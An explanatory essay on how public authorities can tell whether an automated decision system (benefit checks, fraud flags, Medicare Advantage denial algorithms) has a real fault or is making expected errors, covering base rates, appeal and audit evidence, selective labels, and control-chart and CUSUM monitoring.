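# Over-correcting and Under-correcting Algorithmic Errors in Public Policy, and How to Decide When to Intervene

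## What it means to correct an algorithm too much or too little

Governments use software to check benefit claims, pick tax returns for audit, match faces and rank people by risk. Officials approve these systems knowing they will make mistakes. It is harder to work out, once complaints arrive, whether a system has broken or is only making the errors everyone expected, because a complaint from a wronged claimant reads much the same either way. An official who corrects too little leaves people exposed to a defect, while one who corrects too much may throw out a system that was doing better than whatever replaces it.

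New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits and pensions, faced this problem in 2026. A law passed the year before required many recipients to confirm their circumstances annually. It should have exempted pensioners' Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal supplement, but did not. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*, a member of staff raised the matter on 30 April, and staff and clients kept raising it for three months. They were told that the system was operating as intended, which was technically correct because the law as written covered the payment. The ministry treated the complaints as individual concerns and saw no pattern. Senior leaders learned of the problem on 13 August. Over 16,000 pensioners and veterans wrongly lost the payment for a time.

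### Expected errors and faults

An automated decision system is software that makes or advises on decisions about people. It can be anything from a simple rule to a model learned from past cases. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses nearly the same definition. Canada's rules cover everything from fixed rules to neural networks, even where an official makes the final decision, but they exclude software that only applies criteria fixed in law, such as a minimum age. A definition that includes such software is more useful for studying error, because the trouble in New Zealand began with a criterion fixed in law.

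A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags or acts against, and a false negative is a person it should have flagged but did not. Neither proves that anything has gone wrong. *To err is algorithm* (Robohub, 2017) points out that algorithms err even on routine predictions from unbiased data. MacIver (2020), writing about quality checks in general, describes two ways to handle such errors. One is to assign a cost to each kind of error and minimise the total. The other is to set a tolerable rate for one kind and then reduce the other as far as possible. Either way, whoever approves the system accepts some errors in advance.

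A fault is a defect in the system, its data or its use that produces additional errors. It can occur outside the code. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) describes how British officials stopped child benefit because data wrongly showed that families had emigrated. The fault was in the data and in how staff used them.

An official should often expect many errors even from a system with no fault. Suppose that 10,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them are ineligible. A check that catches 90% of the ineligible and wrongly flags 5% of the eligible would miss 20 ineligible people and wrongly flag 490 eligible ones.

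| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Eligible | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The check flags 180 people correctly and 490 incorrectly, so 73% of the people it flags are eligible, even though it is working as designed. This happens because the base rate, which here is the share of all claimants who are ineligible, is low. There are 49 eligible claimants for every ineligible one, so the small share of eligible claimants who are flagged outnumbers the large share of ineligible claimants who are. If 20% of claimants were ineligible, the same check would flag 1,800 people correctly and 400 incorrectly, and 82% of its flags would be correct.

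The 2% figure is invented but plausible. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, a minister put benefit fraud at 2.2%, although fraud and ineligibility are different measures.

An algorithm's error rate is therefore best compared with the rate the authority accepted at the start. The fact that most of the people it flags are innocent is not evidence of a fault. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, uses a tool without machine learning to pick housing benefit claims for council staff to review. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), 64% of the claims flagged as high risk in the pilot were wrong. Once the tool was in use, the figure was 37% in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud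 and error* (2024), by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, describes this as a fall from two in three to one in three.

Some of those 200,000 false positives were to be expected. If they made up two-thirds of all flags, councils reviewed roughly 300,000 claims. At the pilot's 36% error rate, the department would have expected about 108,000 of those flags to be wrong. The remaining 90,000 or so need an explanation.

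The success rate may have fallen because the tool got worse at separating good claims from bad, or because a smaller share of claims were wrong. Even if the tool worked exactly as well as it did in the pilot, its success rate would drop from 64% to 36% if the odds of a claim being wrong fell to about a third of what they were. The published figures don't show which of these happened. They do show that full case reviews saved £2.71 for every pound spent on them in 2021–22, so a tool can be worth keeping even when it falls well short of its promise.

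### Acting on a flag and acting on the system

Officials have to decide how strongly to act when an algorithm flags a person, and how strongly to act on evidence about the algorithm itself. These two decisions are easy to confuse.

For the decision about a person, Robohub gives a simple rule. Let *a* be the chance that the decision is right, *r* the reward if it is right and *p* the penalty if it is wrong. The expected value is *ar* − (1 − *a*)*p*, and this is positive only when

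*a* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / *r*.

In the 10,000-claim example, the odds that a flag is right are 180 to 490, so acting on a flag is worthwhile only if acting on a correct one does at least 2.7 times as much good as acting on a wrong one does harm. A phone call asking for a payslip may well meet that condition, but stopping somebody's rent money almost certainly doesn't.

So a flag from a reliable system can justify a phone call without justifying suspending someone's payments. An official who stops payments to everyone flagged because the check works is treating a fact about the system as a fact about each person. Scrapping the check because most of the people it flags are innocent is the reverse mistake.

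DWP has at least once changed the first decision without, as far as has been reported, changing the second. The Guardian reported that the department had stopped routinely suspending claims flagged by a different tool, an AI-based fraud detector, after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. The change did not make the detector more accurate, but it meant that a wrong flag did less harm to the person who received it. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found something similar with a decision-support tool that staff could override: disparities by race and income were substantially smaller in the decisions people made with the tool than in the algorithm's output alone. This is good evidence that discretion can reduce the effect of a system's errors, but it does not justify leaving the errors in place, because the reduction lasts only as long as staff keep overriding the tool.

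People disagree about how much harm a mild response does. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells pensioners that being selected for review does not mean they are under suspicion, but also that the council will suspend their claim if they do not complete the review within a month. The mild response therefore becomes a severe one for someone who is ill or never opens the letter. However, an inquiry by Britain's information commissioner into a sample of 11 local authorities found no evidence that such algorithmic tools had harmed claimants or cost them money. The sample was small, though, and stress is harder to find in records than a missed payment.

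*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, in IBTimes UK, describes a trial that involves both decisions. The DWP is testing a machine learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, staff should review. A member of staff will decide every selected case, which limits how much weight a flag carries. Separately, the department's top official said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. For that commitment to work, somebody has to write down the expected performance as a number beforehand. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, and whether 21% would count as failure depends on the number chosen.

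### False alarms and missed faults

For the decision about the system there are four possible outcomes.

| | The authority leaves the system alone | The authority intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has a fault** | Missed fault: the extra errors go on | Right call, if the response fits the fault |
| **The system has no fault** | Right call: only the accepted errors go on | False alarm: the authority pays for a change it did not need |

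A false alarm is the mistaken conclusion that the system has a fault. It is easy to confuse with a false positive. In the example, the 490 wrongly flagged claimants are false positives. If their complaints wrongly persuade the official that the check has broken, that one conclusion is a false alarm.

A missed fault is concluding that the system is sound when it has a fault. Suppose a supplier changes the format of an income file, and the check starts to flag 8% of eligible claimants instead of 5%. Wrong flags rise from 490 to 784. An official who answers every complaint with "some wrong flags are normal" is telling the truth and missing the fault. (Real changes are seldom this clear, which is why statisticians use control limits, bounds on the ordinary ups and downs of a count.)

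The harm from a false alarm is easier to overlook than the harm from a missed fault, which has obvious victims, because it depends on the fallback process, meaning how decisions are made once the system is off. Suppose the official scraps the check to protect eligible claimants and has staff review 670 randomly chosen claims instead. If 2% of claimants are ineligible, staff will find about 13 of them rather than 180, and will put about 657 eligible claimants through a review rather than 490.

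Wrongly discarding a good algorithm can mean losing large benefits. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimate that the algorithms they studied in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education each produced large social benefits at no net cost to the government. They call for more development and careful evaluation of such tools, rather than simply rolling them out. Their estimates indicate how large the loss could be, but officials can't use them to judge whether a particular algorithm is good.

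She usually cannot tell from a single complaint either. The Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up* describes Tom Evison, aged 84, who handed in his documents on time and still lost two payments. His Disability Allowance stopped because the ministry had a backlog of paperwork, and his Winter Energy Payment stopped because of the gap in the law. His one grievance, about $200 missing from a fortnight's money, came from two defects. Both followed from the same change in the law, but they needed different remedies, because more staff would have cleared the backlog without closing the gap.

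### Too late, too wide, too drastic, too long

The table does not separate what an authority believes from what it does, and the two can differ. An authority may know about a fault and leave it alone, or it may pause a system it thinks is probably sound while someone investigates. Over-correction and under-correction refer only to what the authority does. An authority over-corrects when its response is larger, wider or longer than the evidence and the harm justified at the time, and under-corrects when its response is smaller, narrower or later than they justified.

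In political science, Maor (2012), in *Policy overreaction*, criticised studies of policy success and failure for leaving out policies that were "too much" or "too soon", which are separate failings. A response can go wrong in its timing, scope (how many people, places or functions it covers), size (how drastic it is) or duration.

Because these vary independently, one response can be too weak in one respect and too strong in another. Suppose the income file comes from one payroll company and affects one region. Complaints begin in March, but the ministry does nothing until September, when it switches off every income check in the country. It keeps them off for two years, although the supplier repaired the file in October. The ministry under-corrected for the people wrongly flagged over the summer and over-corrected for everyone who depended on the checks afterwards. People can't settle whether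 the ministry "overreacted" until they specify in which respect.

New Zealand's response came more than three months late but was not obviously excessive. The ministry paid the arrears, and the president of Grey Power, an advocacy group for older people, said the money arrived almost immediately after the ministry saw its mistake. It is arguable whether the response was large enough, since nobody received compensation because the law did not authorise it.

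Governments sometimes respond disproportionately on purpose. In the LSE's *Crisis management and disproportionate policy rhetoric and doctrines*, the same political scientist distinguishes disproportionate responses made in error from those that governments choose, for instance as a form of drama. Daugbjerg and McConnell (2021), in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, accept that his work captures an imbalance between problems and interventions, but think it is incomplete and should also weigh the politics. Their argument has some merit. A minister who withdraws a sound system because the public no longer trusts it may be solving a real problem, but she should say whether she is responding to distrust or to a fault in the system.

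### Judging a response by what was known

Suppose two agencies have identical evidence, which puts the chance of a fault at about one in four, and both pause their systems for a fortnight to investigate. One finds a serious fault, and the newspapers praise its vigilance. The other finds nothing and has to explain the backlog. Because they made the same decision for the same reasons, the pause was either sensible for both or for neither. The table classes the second agency's pause as a false alarm, but that does not make it an over-correction, which depends on the evidence at the time.

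Officials also learn the wrong lesson when they are judged by results. An agency that ignored strong warnings and got lucky will ignore the next ones, and an agency blamed for a reasonable pause will hesitate to make another. People's views of institutional error also depend on when they are asked. In experiments by Eitan Rude and Franklin Shaddy, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Institutions Make Mistakes*, participants endorsed seemingly harsh policies and then changed their minds after the fact. The same people may therefore support strict checks one year and be angry about the resulting errors the next.

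An authority should be judged on what it could have learned by asking a few simple questions, as well as on what it knew. On 30 April nobody in the New Zealand ministry could have been sure how far the problem reached, and one query did not justify halting the annual checks. But the ministry's own reviewers later said the query should have led it to ask whether the law was doing what its makers intended. The government also hadn't found out enough about the second defect. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that the prime minister told Parliament he was confident that automated decision-making and mandatory reviews had caused no wrongful cancellations of main benefits. The backlog had led to the suspension of main benefits for 2,460 people, but the ministry could not at first say how many because the information was in individual client files.

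The standard also changes as evidence comes in. DWP's decision to adopt the housing benefit tool looks reasonable given a pilot in which 64% of flags were right, assuming the pilot was sound. Keeping the tool after a year in which 37% were right was a new decision, which the pilot result could no longer justify, though the savings may.

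## How errors come to light, and what each source misses

The 37% success rate that cast doubt on the DWP's housing benefit tool came from reviews of claims the tool had flagged, so it doesn't show how many incorrect claims the tool missed. Most evidence about automated decision systems has a similar gap, because the decisions that get reviewed are not a random sample.

| Source | Who produces it | How soon it arrives | Errors it cannot show |
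|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and call volumes | People affected | Days or weeks | Errors in people's favour, and losses they do not notice |
| Staff overrides | Caseworkers | The same day | Errors staff share with the system, and cases they never see |
| Appeals | People who contest a decision, and whoever rules on it | Weeks or months | Errors nobody contests |
| Later outcomes | Courts, hospitals, payment offices | Months or years | What would have happened under a different decision |
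| Outside investigations | Watchdogs, journalists, legislators, litigants | Often years | Errors outside the investigators' scope |
| Random audits | The authority or a watchdog | Weeks to years | Errors too rare for the sample or invisible in the file |

### Complaints, calls and overrides

Complaints are usually the first sign of an error, since people who lose a payment call within days. But people complain only if they notice the decision, think it is wrong and expect complaining to help. Someone who receives money by mistake has little reason to call, so complaints rarely reveal false negatives.

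Small losses can also escape notice. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes one example. Medicare Advantage plans are private and cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. One insurer's software chose the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, and the insurer refused a $108 bill. The insurer discovered the mistake only when the inspectors asked for data, and then said the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

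Call volumes are harder to interpret than complaints because calls also rise when an authority posts a large batch of letters or introduces an unpopular rule. A jump in calls is a good reason to read some files, but it can't show how many decisions are wrong.

When a caseworker overrides the software's advice, the override is evidence of a possible error that is available the same day, with a reason if the form asks for one. However, override rates depend on what managers reward. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a piece critical of insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the care management company naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Staff under such a rule would seldom depart from the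 algorithm, even if it were often wrong.

### Appeals

A successful appeal is stronger evidence of an error than a complaint because somebody has re-examined the case. But the people who appeal aren't typical of everyone who received a decision.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 adverse decisions are wrong. Suppose also that 5% of the people wrongly treated and 1% of those rightly treated appeal, and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

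| | Decisions | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Right | 8,000 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 180 | 100 |

When the true error rate is 20%, a critic can truthfully report that 56% of appeals succeed, and the authority can reply, also truthfully, that reviewers overturned only 1% of its decisions. The success rate of appeals overstates the error rate because wronged people are five times as likely to appeal as people whose decisions were correct. The 1% figure is too low because it leaves out the 1,900 wronged people who never appealed.

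The relationship is simple to write down. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, and let *k* be how many times likelier a wronged person is to appeal than a rightly treated one. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

successful appeals / failed appeals = *k* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

In the example this is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, or 100 to 80. Anyone who knew *k* could work back to the error rate. A 56% success rate implies that 20% of decisions are wrong if *k* is 5, but only 6% if *k* is 20. Appeal records alone aren't enough to calculate *k*, because it depends on how many of the people who didn't appeal were wronged.

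Appeal counts can also change even if the decisions stay the same. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year. Successful appeals per denial therefore rose by about half, perhaps only because more people had learned to appeal.

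And appeals inform only an authority that reads them. Australia's government ignored tribunal rulings against Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

### The Medicare Advantage dispute

An ongoing dispute in the United States involves figures much like those in the example. In 2023 families sued UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, over an algorithm called nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. The families base it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, fewer than two in every thousand denials were reversed on appeal, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong.

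The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* objects that reversal rates do not directly correspond to false positive or false negative rates. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict for coverage decisions. The court has not settled either point, and over the summer of 2026 it had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

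Better figures arrived in June 2026, in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The inspectors looked at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those, or 97% where naviHealth had issued the denial. (The lawsuit concerns stays that the insurer cut short, so the figures do not test nH Predict directly.)

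Insurers reversed 17% of all the denials on appeal and upheld fewer than 1%, and nobody contested the other 82%. If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, between 17% and 99% of all the denials were wrong. The inspectors were right that the reversals raise concerns about the uncontested denials, but appeal results can't narrow this range.

Even the 17% isn't a reliable minimum. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an insurer may reverse a denial on appeal because a denial it upholds goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. A rate that high may reflect a habit of conceding as much as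 a judgement about each patient.

Reversal rates in other markets give this explanation some support. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the 2025 rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Of the three, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. Doctors may also supply a missing document on appeal, so a reversed denial could have been correct given the original file.

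In 2019, insurers reversed over 80% of the denials that were appealed. To compare, the inspectors drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from the first week of June that year and had coding experts and physicians re-examine them. They estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and that only 3% both met the rules and had their denials reversed within three months. From largest to smallest, these three figures correspond to the 56%, 20% and 1% in the example.

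If 13% of denials were wrong and every appeal was decided correctly, an 80% success rate would mean that wronged patients were about 27 times as likely to appeal as other patients who were denied. That seems too high. Insurers probably also reversed many denials that the inspectors would have accepted, though the two sources cover different insurers and periods.

This evidence does not rule out problems with nH Predict. The 13% figure covers all kinds of care and dates from five years before the nursing-facility figures, and denials of nursing care may be much worse. Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, quotes the inspectors as saying they plan to review a sample of case files on care after a hospital stay. That review could answer the question left open by the appeals.

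### Later outcomes and selective labels

For some decisions, the outcome is known only for people whom the authority treated in a certain way. A court can see whether a defendant released on bail returns, but nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have returned. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives a second example, from child welfare, where a foster placement can appear in the data only if staff chose to investigate the family. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists others in medical testing, credit and financial auditing.

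The benefit check from the earlier example has the same problem. In that example, it caught 180 ineligible claimants and missed 20, a detection rate of 90%. If it had missed 200, the rate would have been 47%, but the files on the 670 claims it flagged would look exactly the same.

Researchers have found partial ways round this. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one that relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one releases 70%. Researchers take the people the lenient judge released and have the algorithm choose which of them to detain, until it too releases only 70% of the caseload. They know which of these people were rearrested, so they can compare the algorithm's results with the strict judge's. Algorithms outperformed some judges on this test. The method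 doesn't work for a national benefit system with one set of rules, because there is no more lenient decision-maker to compare with.

An alternative is to fill in the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail at this. These corrections give extra weight to known cases that resemble the unknown ones, but no such cases exist if the authority never released anyone of that type. They propose using experts' decisions to fill in outcomes for cases on which the experts consistently agree. This is sensible when the experts are good, but if they share a prejudice, the method treats their prejudiced judgments as true outcomes.

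Errors are even harder to detect when a judge saw something that isn't in the data, such as how a defendant behaved in court. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only a range of possible answers unless one makes further assumptions.

Decisions based on an algorithm can also change the outcomes later used to judge it. Suppose a child welfare tool flags 100 families, 40 of which would come to harm without help. Support workers visit all 100 and prevent harm in 20 of the 40. The records then show harm in only 20 families, so the tool's flags appear to have been right 20% of the time instead of 40%. More effective visits would make the tool look even less accurate. An official who scrapped it on this evidence would be mistaking prevented harm for false alarms.

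Unresolved cases cause a simpler problem, which is that the error rate depends on how they are counted. Suppose an authority stops 1,000 payments, and after three months it has restored 300, confirmed that 200 people were ineligible and heard nothing from the other 500. It can report a 30% error rate by treating everyone who hasn't replied as ineligible, while a critic can report 60% by counting only the resolved cases. The final figure could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, because people who don't reply may be ineligible, or they may be ill or have moved house. The conflicting counts in Britain's child benefit case are another reason to ask how many cases were still open.

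### Outside investigations

An outside investigator's main advantage is the power to demand records. Medicare's administrators do not yet routinely collect data on denials by type of care, so the nursing-facility figures exist only because the inspectors obtained them from insurers. Litigants can learn more about the system itself. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how nH Predict was built.

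This evidence comes late. The inspectors published their 2019 sample in April 2022, and their June 2024 figures took two years. An insurers' group replied that the data were old and that health plans had since dropped millions of authorisation requirements. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the remaining decisions have improved.

Investigators also look where they expect problems, and readers may conclude more than the findings support. In July 2026 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about a denial rate that had risen to 12.9%, and calculated that the increase would mean thousands of additional denials over a full year. The increase justifies asking for an explanation, but it doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

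### Random audits

A random audit avoids most of these problems because chance picks the cases. If staff re-examine a random sample of all the system's decisions, including those about people it did not flag, the share of errors in the sample estimates the share overall. No other source in the table can estimate both false positives and false negatives. The 2019 audit estimated only one of the two because the inspectors sampled only denials.

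The audit can be small and still useful. In the benefit example, staff already review the 670 flagged claims, so the audit needs to cover only the 9,330 unflagged ones. Suppose staff review 300 of these at random. If the check worked as designed and missed 20 ineligible people, there is about an even chance that the sample contains none of them. If it missed 200, the sample should contain six or seven, and the chance of finding none is about one in 700. Reviewing 300 files therefore can't measure a rare error precisely, but it can reveal that a check misses half the ineligible people.

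The audit mostly takes staff time. At three hours a file, one person would need about half a year to review 300 files. The audit also puts eligible people through a review, so staff should use records they already hold where possible and should not suspend anyone for being slow to reply. Harder judgements take more people. The inspectors put disputed medical cases to a panel of three physicians.

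An authority that wants to know how often its system fails needs to keep some of its audit sample random. Authorities often want to focus on suspicious cases, and the inspectors recommended that Medicare's administrators consider targeting types of care with a history of wrongful denials, where auditors would find more of them. Targeting is a good way to find errors to correct, but the resulting error rate applies only to the targeted cases.

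### What to ask of a reported error rate

An error rate describes only the decisions it was measured on. The inspectors' 13% is the share of denials that were wrongful. Insurers denied about 5% of requests in 2018, so wrongful denials would be roughly 0.65% of all requests. Similarly, 21% of Universal Credit reviews find a payment error, but the DWP chose which claims to review, so the error rate among all claims could be different.

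The inspectors also counted only reversals made within three months of the denials, so their 3% would probably have grown with time. Some insurers' published figures are even harder to interpret. KFF notes that an insurer can report approving 0% of appeals without saying whether it rejected them all or received none.

Finally, the errors found depend on who checks the decisions and against what standard. In a first appeal, the insurer reviews its own decision. The inspectors brought in their own physicians and applied Medicare's coverage rules, but official guidance was too vague for them to tell whether insurers could lawfully add stricter criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a scan. An insurer could therefore agree that a request met Medicare's rules and still claim it was entitled to deny it.

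## Telling a real fault from chance variation

A random audit avoids the distortions in complaints and appeals, but the error rate it measures still varies from one audit to the next even when the system has not changed. Suppose an agency makes 40,000 automated decisions a week, accepts that 5% of them will be wrong, and has staff re-examine 400 at random. They will find about 20 errors in a typical week, but some weeks they will find 14 and others 27 because of which files they drew. The agency has to decide whether 27 errors indicate a real fault or only chance variation.

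### Common and special causes

*Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931) addresses this problem in manufacturing. Shewhart asked readers to write the letter *a* over and over. No two come out alike, yet one person's letters stay within a range that distinguishes them from another's. He attributed this kind of variation to chance causes, the many small influences built into a process, and contrasted them with assignable causes, which somebody can find and remove. Followers of the statistician W. Edwards Deming call the two types common and special causes, respectively.

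In an automated decision system, common causes include awkward cases, ambiguous documents and facts missing from the data. A new file format from a supplier or a change in the law would be a special cause.

Special and common causes of variation need different remedies. Hunter, in *Knowledge of Variation*, an introduction to Deming's thinking, advises investigating a special cause quickly, while people still remember what was unusual. For common causes, he advises studying all the results, good and bad, and changing the process itself. He describes a manager who fires whoever was at the desk when a problem appeared, but the same problem returns a few months later with someone else at the desk. An agency that looks for a special cause after every bad week will usually find something to blame, and adjusting a system in response to noise can make its results worse.

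Deming estimated that 94% of problems have common causes. This was his own judgement about organisations, and it may not hold for software, where one bad update can alter every decision overnight. It is still a useful corrective for officials who assume that each bad figure has its own cause.

A stable error rate can also be unacceptable. At 5%, the agency makes 2,000 wrong decisions every week, and a method that looks for change will not flag a rate that stays there. If those decisions do more harm than the agency expected when it approved the system, the agency needs a better system or a different use for this one, even if no week is unusually bad.

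### A control chart for the weekly audit

A control chart plots each week's error rate against limits drawn beforehand. For an accepted error rate *p* and an audit of *n* cases, Shewhart's limits are

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard deviation, written sigma, which measures how far an audited rate typically differs from the true rate by chance. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 400, it is about 0.011, so the limits are 1.7% and 8.3%. A week with 36 errors (9%) would raise an alarm, but a week with 28 (7%) would not. A week below the lower limit is also worth checking, because the reviewers may have become careless.

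An alarm is a reason to look for a cause but does not prove that there is one. If the true error rate is still 5%, the binomial distribution puts the chance that a random weekly sample crosses the upper limit at about two in 1,000, or about once in nine years. Shewhart put the chance of crossing either limit at about three in 1,000. He thought it could be nearer five in 100 when the limits were based on only a few early samples, so a newly monitored system may produce more needless alarms.

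Shewhart said that only the experience of finding real causes behind the alarms could justify setting his limits at three standard deviations, since no theorem could. His evidence included about thirty kinds of telephone part. The average share of defective parts fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in late 1926, as engineers traced and removed the causes behind the alarms. He had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed.

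Narrower limits catch faults sooner but raise more false alarms. The table gives the average wait before an upper alarm in the 400-case audit, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| True error rate | Three-sigma limit (34 errors or more) | Two-sigma limit (29 errors or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no fault) | 483 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 6% | 37 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 7% | 7 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 9% | 1.5 weeks | 1.1 weeks |

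(The bell curve that people often use as a shortcut gives 39 weeks instead of 33, because it understates how often high counts occur.)

If the true rate rises to 7%, the agency makes 800 extra wrong decisions a week. It would make about 5,700 extra wrong decisions before the three-sigma rule raised an alarm, and about 1,800 before the two-sigma rule did. But the two-sigma rule also sends staff looking for a nonexistent fault between one and two times a year. Those false alarms are well worth accepting if staff only have to spend a day reading files, but probably not if an alarm automatically stops payments.

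*Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* points out that reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. A larger audit can reduce both. With 1,600 cases a week, the three-sigma rule would detect a rise to 7% in about a week and a half. But at three hours a file, even 400 reviews a week would occupy more than thirty full-time staff. Many agencies will therefore have to audit fewer cases, or audit monthly and wait months instead of weeks to detect a rise.

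### Where to centre the chart, and what it assumes

An agency can centre the chart on the error rate it accepted, to check whether the system meets that standard, or on the system's own past average, to check whether something has changed. Shewhart treated these as separate questions and gave an example where the data looked stable but probably did not meet the accepted standard.

The DWP's housing benefit tool shows why the choice of baseline matters. Its success rate stayed close to its own average for three years, so a chart centred on that average might not have raised an alarm. A chart centred on the pilot's much higher rate would have raised one in the first year.

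With very large samples, the formula flags even small changes, so an agency should also ask whether a change is big enough to matter. In the tool's case, if councils reviewed roughly 100,000 claims a year, chance alone would move the success rate by only a fraction of a percentage point, and even the three-point dip in the second year would count as an alarm. Something did change that year, but it could have been as minor as the mix of councils taking part.

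The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. If one faulty file from an employer produces thirty wrong decisions, the count will vary more than the formula allows, and the chart will raise alarms too often. Counting the file as one event partly solves this. An overall chart can also hide a fault confined to one region or group, so regions and groups need to be compared separately.

### Adding up weak evidence

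A control chart treats each week separately, so five slightly bad weeks in a row count no more than one. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up each week's deviation from the expected level.

The agency first chooses a rise in the error rate worth catching, such as from 5% to 7%. In 400 cases, that is 28 expected errors instead of 20, and the midpoint is 24. Each week, staff subtract 24 from the number of errors and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. They investigate when the total reaches a threshold, here 13.

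| Week | Errors | Errors minus 24 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 29 | +5 | 8 |
| 3 | 22 | −2 | 6 |
| 4 | 30 | +6 | 12 |
| 5 | 28 | +4 | 16 |

No week comes near the 34 errors that the three-sigma rule requires, but the running total passes its threshold of 13 in week 5. With this threshold, false alarms come roughly once in ten years, about as often as under the three-sigma rule, while the average wait to detect a rise to 7% falls from about seven weeks to four. But the running total can be slower to catch a sudden jump. A single week with 36 errors would trigger the three-sigma rule but raise the running total from zero to only 12, so it makes sense to run both charts.

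Repeating an ordinary significance test as audits accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the official runs it once, at a time she fixed beforehand. If she tests all the audits so far every Friday, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests, and it approaches certainty if she never stops. If she instead runs a separate 5% test on each week's files, the chance over a year is 93%.

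Sequential tests account for repeated checks. In one version, the official starts with £1 of pretend money and bets, file by file, that the error rate has risen from 5% to 7%. Each error multiplies her money by 0.07/0.05, or 1.4, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.93/0.95, or about 0.979. If the true rate is still 5%, the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 = 1. Someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, however often she checks her balance. If the official raises an alarm at £20, her risk of ever raising a needless one is therefore at most 5%. Two weeks with 28 errors each would bring her to £20.

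This guarantee has a serious drawback for systems that work well at first. Each week at 5% cuts her money to about a quarter, so if a fault starts after six good months, she needs roughly another six months to win back the losses and reach £20. CUSUM is nearly the same calculation on a logarithmic scale, but it avoids this delay because its total can't fall below zero. That floor removes the lifetime guarantee, so a CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, but for a system that runs for years I expect fast detection to matter more.

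### Recent methods for monitoring AI systems

Much recent work on AI monitoring focuses on catching individual failures as they happen, so it is more relevant to handling a single output than to judging whether the whole system has a fault.

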